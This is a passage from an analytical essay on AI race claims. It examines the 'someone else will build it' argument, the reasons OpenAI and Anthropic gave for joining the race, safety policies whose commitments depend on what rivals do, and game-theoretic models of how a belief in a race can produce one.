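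Motivated belief and honest error are much harder to separate, because in both cases the speaker says the same thing in public and in private. A single mistake seldom shows which it was, but a long series might. If a company's mistakes about China were honest and independent, perhaps half would favour its business, and ten in a row would do so only about once in a thousand times. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since one wrong belief about China can produce several wrong claims. Someone also has to establish first that they were mistakes. But such a record could be compiled for companies that have been making predictions about China since 2017.

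It also helps to know whether the belief or the interest came first. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays on the race to superintelligence and then launched a fund that invests in it. Unless he was planning the fund as he wrote, his investments can't explain his belief, though they may make it harder for him to give up. At Facebook, the interest came first. The company had reason to please Beijing while it hoped to enter China, and reason to warn about Beijing when it faced regulation at home. Zuckerberg changed his emphasis accordingly. This pattern suggests motivated belief or opportunism more than honest error, but it doesn't show which of the two it was.

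## Whether a true race claim would justify moving fast

Suppose a company has checked its race claim and found it true: the rival is heading for the same goal and will not stop. Suppose its managers also think the world would be safer if nobody built such powerful AI for another ten years. Many people in their position would say they may as well build it, because if they don't, someone else will. In full, the argument runs:

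1. It would be better if nobody built this AI soon.
2. If we don't build it, someone else will, just as soon and just as dangerously.
3. So holding back would not make the outcome any better.
4. An act is wrong only if holding back would have made the outcome better.
5. So it is not wrong for us to build it.

A rival's refusal to stop doesn't establish step 2, which requires others to replace everything the company would have done. When a scientist turns down a job at a weapons laboratory, the next applicant takes it, but an AI company that stays out of the race leaves no vacancy to fill. Some of its staff, money and chips would go to rivals, but there would probably be one fewer project, and powerful AI might arrive later.

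Even if the argument works, it only permits the company to build. To justify hurrying, the company must also show that the outcome would be better if it arrived first than if the rival did.

### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says that his refusal would make no difference. Glover points out that a hired killer could use the same excuse. Most of us would not take it seriously from a killer, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences.

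He rejects the familiar reply, "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone equally qualified would take the job. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same then leads to the same answer as asking what would happen if this one scientist took it. If a state in a nuclear standoff ignored what others would do, it might conclude that it should disarm, and its enemies could then destroy it. People who make race claims can fairly cite this passage.

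Glover is more hopeful about the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can do more useful research, may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects may be negligible for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers, but they could be very large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. The leading AI companies are much more like Russell, because legislators would notice if one of them closed its laboratories and explained why.

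Glover also warns against treating a small difference as none. In his example, 100 bandits raid a village and each steals a different villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit has noticeably harmed any villager, but the villagers are as hungry as the first time. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

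He treats all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections differently. But a developer who adds half a percentage point to the probability of a catastrophe can't treat that increase as zero, because the probability rises by degrees, even though a catastrophe might seem to be an all-or-nothing outcome.

Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the essay, says Glover accepts that an act which truly changes nothing isn't wrong. On that view step 4 holds, and the argument depends on step 2. In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen challenges the same step in a defence of arms sales that the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond has used, arguing that the sales often do harm the regime's victims, even though other sellers are waiting. If the "someone else will" defence can fail for arms sales, an AI company can't assume that it works for AI.

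### No difference, safer hands, influence

Developers who say that someone else will build it may be offering any of three defences, which need different evidence.

The no-difference defence is that a company's restraint would change nothing. This is true only if others would replace its work completely and on the same schedule. The best evidence would come from studying a developer that left the field or fell badly behind, to see whether its rivals absorbed its people and chips and whether the best models kept improving at the same rate. If a company tells investors it is years ahead of everyone else, that is evidence against its use of this defence.

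The safer-hands defence is that the company would do the work more safely than whoever would otherwise win. This holds only if the company is more careful than its rivals, stays so when one of them is close behind, and has a realistic chance of winning. Its entry must also not add more danger than its care removes. Mission statements are poor evidence of any of this. Outside comparisons of safeguards are better evidence, and so are cases where the company delayed a release at a real loss to itself while a competitor was catching up.

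The influence defence is that a company at the frontier can change how the others behave. *The Morality of Substitution Intervention* discusses a similar argument about British arms sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, which holds that even if the war is unjust, selling the weapons puts Britain in a position to limit the harm. That helps the victims only if Britain uses its position. An AI company that makes this defence should likewise be able to name a practice that rivals adopted because of it. It should also explain why it had to build frontier models to achieve this, since universities, journalists and legislators influence AI companies without training any models.

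A company can't consistently rely on all three. It can't be making AI safer if its absence would change nothing. If it takes credit for its good effects, it can no longer defend itself by saying that it makes no difference, and it must count its bad effects too.

### When joining stops being worthwhile

In a hypothetical race, three developers have equal chances of building superintelligence first, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent whichever of them wins. A fourth, more careful developer is deciding whether to join. It would have a 25 percent chance of winning, and the risk if it won would be 8 percent. These numbers are invented to show what the decision depends on.

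If nothing else changed, joining would reduce the average risk from 20 to 17 percent (a quarter of 8 plus three quarters of 20). But the newcomer makes the race more crowded, so everyone takes a little less care, which adds 1 percentage point whoever wins. It also brings the arrival date forward, and each lost year of safety research adds another point.

If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If its joining brings superintelligence one year sooner, the risk is 19 percent and joining is still worthwhile. At two years sooner, the risk is 20 percent, the same as if it had stayed out. At three years, the risk is 21 percent, so joining makes the world more dangerous even though the developer is much safer than its rivals.

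The break-even point moves a lot when one assumption changes:

| Assumption | Joining stops being worthwhile when AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|
| As above | 2 years |
| The newcomer has a 10% chance of winning | About 10 weeks |
| Pressure from rivals raises the newcomer's own risk from 8% to 14% | 6 months |
| Each lost year adds 2 points of risk instead of 1 | 1 year |
| The other three copy some of its safeguards, each cutting its risk by 2 points | 3.5 years |
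| The newcomer has a 50% chance of winning | 5 years |

Joining the race is worthwhile only if the newcomer's chance of winning multiplied by its safety advantage, plus whatever its influence achieves, exceeds the harm from haste and crowding. Getting ahead usually means going faster, so the harm from the extra haste has to be subtracted from the benefit that the bottom row seems to show. Raising a developer's chance of winning from 25 to 50 percent gains 3 points, so it is worthwhile only if the extra haste loses less than that. A company therefore has to repeat the calculation each time it considers speeding up, and can't rely on the answer it got when it was founded.

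The example covers only catastrophe. Powerful AI could also cure diseases, and people who are ill now have a strong interest in getting it soon. Someone who gives that a lot of weight will see a lost year as less harmful, or may even count it as a gain.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic joined

Sam Altman made the "someone else will" argument in a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, with whom he later co-founded OpenAI. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman's argument assumes that AI is coming regardless and adds the claim that OpenAI would develop it more safely than Google.

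OpenAI's 2018 charter added the influence defence, saying that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge to affect how AGI turned out. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. That promise follows from the safer-hands defence, because if the likely winner is as careful as the newcomer, the newcomer's entry makes the race more hurried and crowded without making the outcome safer.

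OpenAI was set up as a safer alternative to Google, and people who had left OpenAI soon founded Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each group of founders may have been right about the company before it. But each new company adds a competitor, and a developer's safety advantage shrinks if some of its rivals are careful too.

Dario Amodei's argument relies mainly on Anthropic's influence over other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the idea behind Anthropic was to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which the company didn't exist. That is the right comparison. Anthropic would reduce the risk through a "race to the top", which means showing that responsible practices are possible and letting the competition for staff, customers and good press push other companies to adopt them. Amodei says this "does not mean rushing to build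 safe AI faster" than others build unsafe AI.

Amodei gives hiring as an example. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but he names neither the companies nor the practices, so outsiders can't check his claim.

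The laws are better evidence. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that safety frameworks like the one Anthropic published in 2023 were a foundation for the California and New York laws and for the EU's AI Act. Rules that bind every developer matter much more than one company's good conduct, because they reduce the risk whichever developer wins the race. It is harder to say how much of this influence depended on Anthropic having frontier models. Legislators probably listen more closely to a company that builds the technology, but they could have copied a good framework from a smaller company.

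Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This contradicts the no-difference defence, and he doesn't estimate how much faster AI has advanced because of Anthropic. In the example above, whether a careful developer should have joined depends on the size of that speed-up.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a year lost early on because of Anthropic's founding mattered little, since researchers could have done little with it, but losing a year because of Anthropic now would matter much more. His view therefore makes Anthropic's decision to join the race easier to defend, but makes it harder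 to justify going faster to stay at the front.

Anthropic will find it hard to act on this alone. In Mowshowitz's reading (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), the company tells investors in its prospectus that it plans to use AI to improve AI and will lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and it treats a slower pace as something for the whole industry. Mowshowitz also reports, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), that the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place", and that the critic Nathan Calvin held this against it. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better. In his November essay, he says the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. That matters because if safety were possible only from first place, every safety-minded company would have to try to overtake the others.

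In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed choices that he says cost Anthropic commercially, including strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for California's law when AI regulation was unpopular. Such choices are the right kind of evidence that Anthropic is a safer developer than its rivals. They show that it will give up some revenue for safety, but not that it would give up its place at the frontier.

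### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies publish policies on the safeguards they will have in place before they train or release dangerous models. Two of these policies now make some safeguards depend on what competitors do.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. When OpenAI later published a separate document to meet new legal requirements, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the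 foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Anthropic has changed its policy more. According to GovAI, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

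The policy's reason is a race claim that if one developer paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix says when competitors' conduct would oblige Anthropic to act. It mostly concerns "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. The last row below is not in the appendix and shows the case that it leaves out:

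| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their safety, and delay as needed to do so |
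| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and can't show that the risk is contained | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic's policy paper on China left open how much of a lead the company would give up for safety. According to the top row, it would give up all of a significant lead if it had to. This commitment is real and could be very expensive.

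Race claims describe the situation in the bottom row, where the policy leaves Anthropic free to go ahead. Anthropic may be in that situation now. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

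However, the appendix doesn't oblige Anthropic to hurry. It says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Pausing releases doesn't pause development, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, but it seems to be more than the written policy required.

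### Honest conditions or advance excuses?

A company's promise to hold back if its rivals do can be honest. In an assurance game it is also sensible, because rivals then know that their restraint will be returned. The condition is an excuse if nothing the company could realistically learn would require it to give anything up.

Neither clause is quite that empty, but they have different weaknesses. OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until it confirms that a rival has released something dangerous, so it must keep them while it is unsure. Under Anthropic's appendix, the duty to delay begins only with clear or strong evidence about competitors, who have good reason to keep their plans secret, so Anthropic may go ahead while it is unsure. But Anthropic's clause can also tighten its conduct when rivals are careful, while OpenAI's can only loosen its safeguards.

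Both clauses also allow the bandits' reasoning. OpenAI asks whether its own adjustment would meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic allows for what it calls marginal risk analysis, arguing that its systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Suppose five developers each relax a safeguard because doing so adds only one percentage point to a danger that the other four have made unavoidable. Each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the total risk by five percentage points.

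Anthropic has put some checks on this. If it relies partly on such an argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must approve the risk report. An outsider could use these disclosures to add up the points. OpenAI's duty to acknowledge an adjustment publicly would also help.

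The history of Anthropic's policy is the best evidence that its conditions are an excuse. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed an important research threshold. Two weeks later it dropped the pledge to pause. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competitors were already moving fast when Anthropic made the pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a breach of trust. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, wasn't at the company when it made the specific commitments and thinks they were a mistake in the first place.

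Karnofsky may be right that a rigid promise was unwise, and an honest company could find, as a threshold came near, that keeping its promise would do more harm than good. But a rival deciding whether to trust "I will if you will" has now seen Anthropic rewrite a stronger promise shortly before it might have had to keep it. If influence works as Amodei says, other companies may also copy Anthropic in rewriting their promises.

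Anthropic could make its condition more credible by making a promise for the case in the bottom row of the table, such as a minimum period of outside testing however close a careless rival was. The delay would be limited and known in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the speed of AI research, and such a promise would fit well there.

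## How belief in a race can produce one

A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do has to guess whether they will, and a wrong guess can come true. The sociologist Robert K. Merton explained how in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear a false rumour that it can't pay its debts. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once.

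A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's sense, is a false belief that causes conduct which makes the belief true. One of his examples is two nations that each think war is inevitable. Each sees the other's moves as offensive and responds with moves it considers defensive, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause one. Merton wrote of a "reign of error" because the person who made the prediction will cite what happened as proof of having been right from the start.

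Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, warns against using the term for every false belief that has real effects. The belief has to lead to behaviour that makes reality match it, and a different belief would have to produce a different reality. For race claims, this means keeping four cases apart:

| Kind of belief | The rival when the belief forms | The rival a year later |
|---|---|---|
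| Correct forecast | Preparing to race | Racing, as it would have done anyway |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Not preparing to race | Racing, because the believers sped up |
| Belief that hides contrary evidence | Not preparing to race | Still not racing, though the believers think it is |
| Suicidal prophecy | Preparing to race | Not racing, because the alarm led to an agreement |

The third row includes an official who takes a new Chinese data centre as proof of haste and a cancelled one as proof of secrecy. The official is wrong, but China's behaviour hasn't changed. The last row uses Merton's name for a prediction that defeats itself. Because such predictions are possible, we shouldn't assume that every warning about a race makes one more likely.

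Race claims include the premise that the rival will continue whatever the speaker's side does. If a claim is self-fulfilling, that premise was false when the speaker made the claim. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand what is happening. He doesn't count British drivers keeping left as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because they know they do it because other drivers do. Two governments that each admitted to racing only because of the other would still have a problem, but they would know what to negotiate about.

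The idea that belief in a race has run ahead of the facts has some support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) wrote in *Against racing to AGI* that some people seemed to think a race to AGI had already begun, but that they did not share this view. Their view is more plausible for the Chinese state than for the American companies, which were plainly competing to build AGI by then. "OpenAI will not stop" can hardly be a false belief that might later come true, although it may have been one ten years ago.

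Biggs also questions one of Merton's examples, in which white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they thought them inferior, and then cited the results as evidence of inferiority. Biggs suspects that the belief was mostly a rationalisation of hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would have changed little. The same doubt applies to a company that would move fast whatever it believed about China. But a company's claim about a race can still come true if the rival believes it, even if the company doesn't.

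### When a small change of mind is enough

In the assurance game used earlier, going slowly pays best only if the rival is slow with a probability of at least two thirds. Suppose a developer puts that probability at 70 percent, and then hears a remark that lowers it to 60. The payoff for going slowly is the same in the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, so one table can cover both:

| Estimated chance that the rival goes slowly | Going slowly (either game) | Going fast (assurance game) | Going fast (prisoner's dilemma) |
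|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

The remark changes the developer's best choice from slow to fast in the assurance game, but makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the developer was going to race anyway. So a race claim can fulfil itself by changing what rivals expect of one another only if they are in something like an assurance game. Someone who insists that AI is a prisoner's dilemma can't also blame race talk for frightening companies into racing.

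Talk of a race is most dangerous when trust is already weak, as in the example, where the developer is close to the threshold. If its trust had instead fallen from 90 percent to 80, going slowly would still have had the higher payoff, 3.2 against 2.8.

Talk can also change the threshold. Suppose the remark is about how terrible it would be to fall behind, and the developer now rates being slow against a fast rival at −1 instead of 0. It still sees a 70 percent chance that the rival will go slowly, but the threshold has risen from two thirds to three quarters. Going slowly now has an expected payoff of 2.5, compared with 2.7 for going fast, so the developer goes fast. If the remark is instead about the size of the prize, and raises the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 5, the developer is in a prisoner's dilemma. Going fast is then better whatever the rival does, so no later reassurance about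 the rival will persuade the developer to slow down. Claims about a decisive strategic advantage may therefore do more lasting harm than claims about what China is doing.

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that fear of being exploited was the strongest force behind such problems. His 1978 paper *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* discusses white residents of Rhodesia who would stay if most others stayed, but wanted to be among the first out if there was an exodus. He argued that a proposed guarantee of fair payment for the property of anyone who left would make them more likely to stay, because they would lose less by leaving late. A credible promise to share the gains from AI with whoever comes second would work in the same way.

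Jervis also describes how a suspicion spreads once someone voices it. If one hunter says that another may desert the group, the others begin to fear that the speaker will desert. That fear makes them more likely to desert, which gives the speaker a better reason to do so, even if the speaker had not considered it before.

The claim "If we don't, they will" can also distort the choice, because it leaves out the possibility that neither side goes ahead. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did, and it concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither did.

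### How one mistake spreads among five developers

With more than two developers, a false belief about one of them can change what all of them do. Suppose there are five, and each will go slowly only if enough of the others do. A and B need all four others to be slow, C needs three, D needs two and E needs one. If everyone expects the others to go slowly, all five can stay slow indefinitely.

Now B wrongly comes to believe that A is about to race:

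| Step | Who races | Others still slow | Others this developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 4, though B believes 3 | 4 |
| 2 | A | 3 (C, D and E) | 4 |
| 3 | C | 2 (D and E) | 3 |
| 4 | D | 1 (E) | 2 |
| 5 | E | 0 | 1 |

B's belief was false at the first step but true at the second. B's managers may feel vindicated, but A's will say, correctly, that they were only responding to B. E, the least inclined of the five to race, ends up racing too, though it would have stayed slow if just one other developer had done the same.

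A small change would have prevented all this. If A had needed only three slow companions instead of four, it would have stayed slow when B sped up, and so would C, D and E. B would have seen that its prediction was wrong. The outcome therefore depends on how nervous the developers are, and especially on whether the first mistake leaves one of them with slightly too few slow companions, so knowing that most of them are calm isn't enough to predict it.

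The example assumes that developers can see who has sped up but can't talk to each other first. If B had asked A and had some reason to trust the answer, the cascade would not have started.

### Two theories of what restraint does

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* set out two theories of how states end up in avoidable conflicts. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes on the book, compares them. In the spiral model, one state punishes or threatens another, expecting better behaviour in return. The other state is frightened or angry, and becomes more aggressive. The first state concludes that it was too mild and tries something harsher. Two states with only minor differences can reach the edge of war this way.

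The deterrence model describes the opposite mistake, in which one state makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour and the other takes it as weakness and demands more. When the first state finally refuses, the other doesn't believe it and may keep pushing until it starts a war. The remedy in this model is firmness, rather than the conciliation that follows from the spiral model, so choosing the wrong model makes things worse.

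Governments in a spiral have trouble recognizing it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, one explanation is that they underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is, think circumstances forced them into it, and assume the other side knows this. They then mistake the hostility they provoked for unprovoked malice. An American official who thinks that chip controls are purely defensive, and that Beijing privately agrees, is likely to read China's response as proof that the official's fears about China were right.

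In another set of notes, MIT OpenCourseWare distinguishes spirals fueled by misperception from tragic spirals, which result from real competition for security. If superintelligence would let its first owner dominate everyone else, both sides could understand each other perfectly and still be afraid. Better information about intentions would end a spiral fueled by misperception, but it might do little to stop a tragic one.

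Which theory fits depends mainly on whether the rival has large undeclared aims, but also on whether the thing at stake is cumulative, meaning that gaining some of it makes it easier to take the rest. AI that helps build better AI is extremely cumulative, and this is the best argument for applying the deterrence model. If the Chinese government secretly wanted superintelligence and America paused, China might use the pause to get ahead and then have no reason to stop. But there is little public evidence that China has this aim, and an American sprint is a risky way to find out, because China would speed up whether it was frightened or ambitious.

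### How fear of a few aggressors reaches everyone

Even when hardly anyone wants an arms race, it can be the only rational outcome. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, prove this for two governments that must each decide, at the same time, whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building costs c, an amount that only the government itself knows. A government that builds alone gains an advantage worth μ, and one that fails to build while its rival does loses d. If p is the chance that the rival builds, a government should build when

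c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

A government whose cost of building is below μ builds regardless of what its rival does. As an invented example, suppose costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, μ is 0.5 and d is 12. Then only 5 percent of possible governments will always build, and the other 95 percent would most prefer that neither side build.

But each government knows that its rival might be one of the 5 percent. At p = 5 percent, the right-hand side of the formula is about 1.1, so governments with costs up to 1.1, which are 11 percent of the total, should build as a precaution. A government that works this out must then allow for an 11 percent chance that its rival will build, so governments with costs up to 1.7 should build too. This raises the share to 17 percent, and repeating the reasoning raises it to 25, 34, 44, 55, 69, 84 and finally 100 percent, before either government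 has bought a weapon.

The proof doesn't depend on those numbers. If F(c) is the share of governments with costs no higher than c, the fear spreads to every government whenever F(c) × d is at least c at every possible cost, however few governments would always build. The fear stops spreading if low-cost governments are rare enough, because a government with moderately high costs then has little reason to expect an armed rival. It also can't spread if everybody knows one side's true preferences. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that the arms race comes from mutual distrust.

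AI developers see each other's systems every few months and can adjust, whereas the model has them choose once, at the same time. Real officials also don't follow ten steps of reasoning about one another's reasoning. The model is therefore more useful as a warning about how much damage a little suspicion can do than as a forecast. It also gives an exact meaning to the common remark that nobody wants to race on AI but everyone has to.

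Baliga and Sjöström then let the two governments talk before they choose. They prove that talking can cut the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero, provided that governments which always build are rare enough. This holds even though no court can enforce a promise and every government wants its rival to stay unarmed, which gives even an aggressive one reason to sound peaceful.

The conversation works because different governments want different things from it. Most are "normal" and have high costs of building. They send a peaceful message and mean it. The few "very tough" governments also send a peaceful message, but they are lying and will build. "Fairly tough" governments fall in between. They mainly want to do the same as their rival, so they care most about knowing what it will do, and they send a hostile message. This makes an arms race more likely, but it removes the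 uncertainty. If both sides send hostile messages, neither builds, and if only one does, both build.

A normal government that hears a peaceful message therefore knows that its rival isn't fairly tough. Fear had spread step by step to governments with slightly higher costs, but with the fairly tough ones ruled out, it can't reach the normal ones. A normal government occasionally trusts a liar and suffers for it, but this happens rarely enough that trust is worthwhile.

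The same game can also end with everyone ignoring all messages and the arms race going ahead. Talk also fails in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side is known to prefer arming. Since the most aggressive governments talk like the most peaceful ones, a gentle speech by Xi or Trump is poor evidence of either leader's intentions. The proof still refutes the argument that negotiation must be pointless because talk is not binding.

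### Outsiders who provoke both sides

Race claims often come from people outside the governments that have to choose whether to race. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) models a conflict between two countries, A and B, with a third player who can only send a public message. This outsider knows how willing A's leader is to act aggressively, but B's leader doesn't. Everyone knows that the outsider wants A to be aggressive and B to stay peaceful.

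Both leaders have good reason to respond to the outsider's provocative message, even though they understand the outsider's motives, because the outsider sends it only when it will work. That is when A's leader is a moderate who would prefer peace but would turn aggressive out of fear of B. On hearing the message, B's leader infers that A is about to become aggressive, and so becomes aggressive too, unless B is committed to peace whatever happens. A's leader expects this and also becomes aggressive.

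Every type of leader in both countries would be better off without the outsider, including A's most aggressive leaders, who share the outsider's preferences but would rather face a peaceful B. The outsider does harm even by saying nothing, because B's leader then learns that A's leader is not one of the moderates whom a provocation would have moved. Those moderates would have chosen peace if unprovoked, so B has more reason to worry than if the outsider had never existed.

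An outsider who wants peace has no such power in this game. Everybody expects a pacifist to send the calming message every time, so it carries no information. This is discouraging for outsiders who hope to talk two governments out of a race, although the 2004 paper shows that the governments themselves can still make one less likely.

The results change if aggression makes the other side back down, as the deterrence model predicts. A pacifist outsider then has influence, but a hawkish one does not. A peace rally in country A leads A's leader to back down and makes B's leader more aggressive. So the models can't settle whether American race talk provokes China or whether American peace talk would embolden it. Answering that requires evidence about how China responds to pressure.

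A technology executive who testifies to Congress resembles the model's outsider in having unusual access to American officials, wanting them to move fast, and speaking in public. Transformer reports that the industry promotes the race with China in hearings, newspaper advertisements and white papers, all of which Beijing can read. The resemblance is weak in another way, because the outsider is persuasive only by keeping quiet most of the time, and an industry that cites China on every occasion gives Beijing little new information each time.

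The 2012 paper also reaches a more hopeful result by including governments that would stay peaceful even if they were sure of facing an aggressor. Suppose costs now run from 0 to 20 and μ is 1. As before, 5 percent of governments always build, but 40 percent now never do. Fear still leads more governments to build, but the spread stops when about 11 percent are building. A developer known to hold back whatever its rivals do can therefore calm rivals that would never make such a promise. This counts in favour of unconditional pledges, such as the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

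### Investors, recruits, legislators and negotiators

A race claim can also create a race without first convincing the rival of anything. The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

Investors who become convinced that the first company to AGI will take everything may put money into several contenders, since they don't know which will win. The company that made the claim then helps its rivals raise money for chips. Researchers may likewise decide that the important work is at the frontier and apply to all the leading laboratories. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, noted that industry groups were already competing for a limited pool of talented researchers.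 Both effects could occur even in a prisoner's dilemma, because they change how fast a rival can go without changing whether it wants to go fast.

A legislature can bind every company in a country at once, so when it drops a safety rule for fear of China, it removes the one thing that might have assured each American company that the others would slow down too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes this effect on domestic law and a similar one abroad, where the arms-race story reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". A negotiator who is certain the other side will cheat asks for little and gets little, and people then treat the failure of the talks as evidence that no agreement was possible.

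That last case fits Merton's definition well. The effect on domestic law fits less well, because a weaker American rule doesn't by itself make China go faster. If China ignores the rule, the people who made the claim have gained lighter regulation, but the claim has not come true. To show that a claim was self-fulfilling, a critic has to trace its effects all the way to the named rival.

Race talk can do damage even if no race follows. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point early, when they considered the risks of the race narrative separately from the risks of an actual race. They worried about conflict and about corner-cutting on safety and governance. Legislators can give up a useful safety test because of a race that doesn't exist. Companies can also cut corners in a race that nobody mentions, so persuading executives to stop using the word would not make their models any safer. Cave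 and Ó hÉigeartaigh also wrote that the talk reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announcement of its ambitions.

### Whether rivals listen to speeches

The main objection to this argument is that rivals respond to chips and models rather than speeches. The Chinese government can read the specifications of American data centres and test American models on the day of release. It had reasons to want advanced AI before any American executive mentioned a race, and because it plans its industries years ahead, it is unlikely to change course over an opinion article.

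*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024), the best-known statement of the contrary view, partly concedes this. It argues that Beijing also hears the race talk aimed at Washington. If China's leaders accepted the companies' premise that falling behind means permanent subjection, they would logically try either to catch up or to stop AI development, for instance by disrupting the production of advanced chips in Taiwan. But most of the steps in the feedback Werner describes between the two countries are actions rather than talk. America restricted chip exports, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, and in May 2024 Beijing announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. That fund was also the third round of state-led investment in a decade, so it continued a well-established policy.

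Werner also grants that openly shared methods, talent and hardware matter far more than rhetoric to whether China catches up. But this concession is about China's ability, and rhetoric could still be self-fulfilling if it leads China to try. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman suggest that whether China tries will depend partly on how fast its leaders think AI is advancing and how hard they expect it to be to close the gap. Export controls directly affect how hard they expect it to be, and American companies' statements about imminent superintelligence could affect how fast they think AI is advancing.

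Hardware also leaves much uncertain about its owner's AI capabilities and intentions. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A row of chips looks the same whether its owner means to sell office software or build a superintelligence. Anyone trying to predict what the owner will do next needs other evidence, including public statements. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) presents a formal model in which an adversary's statements can change what a state believes about its intentions, even though the adversary gives up nothing by making them.

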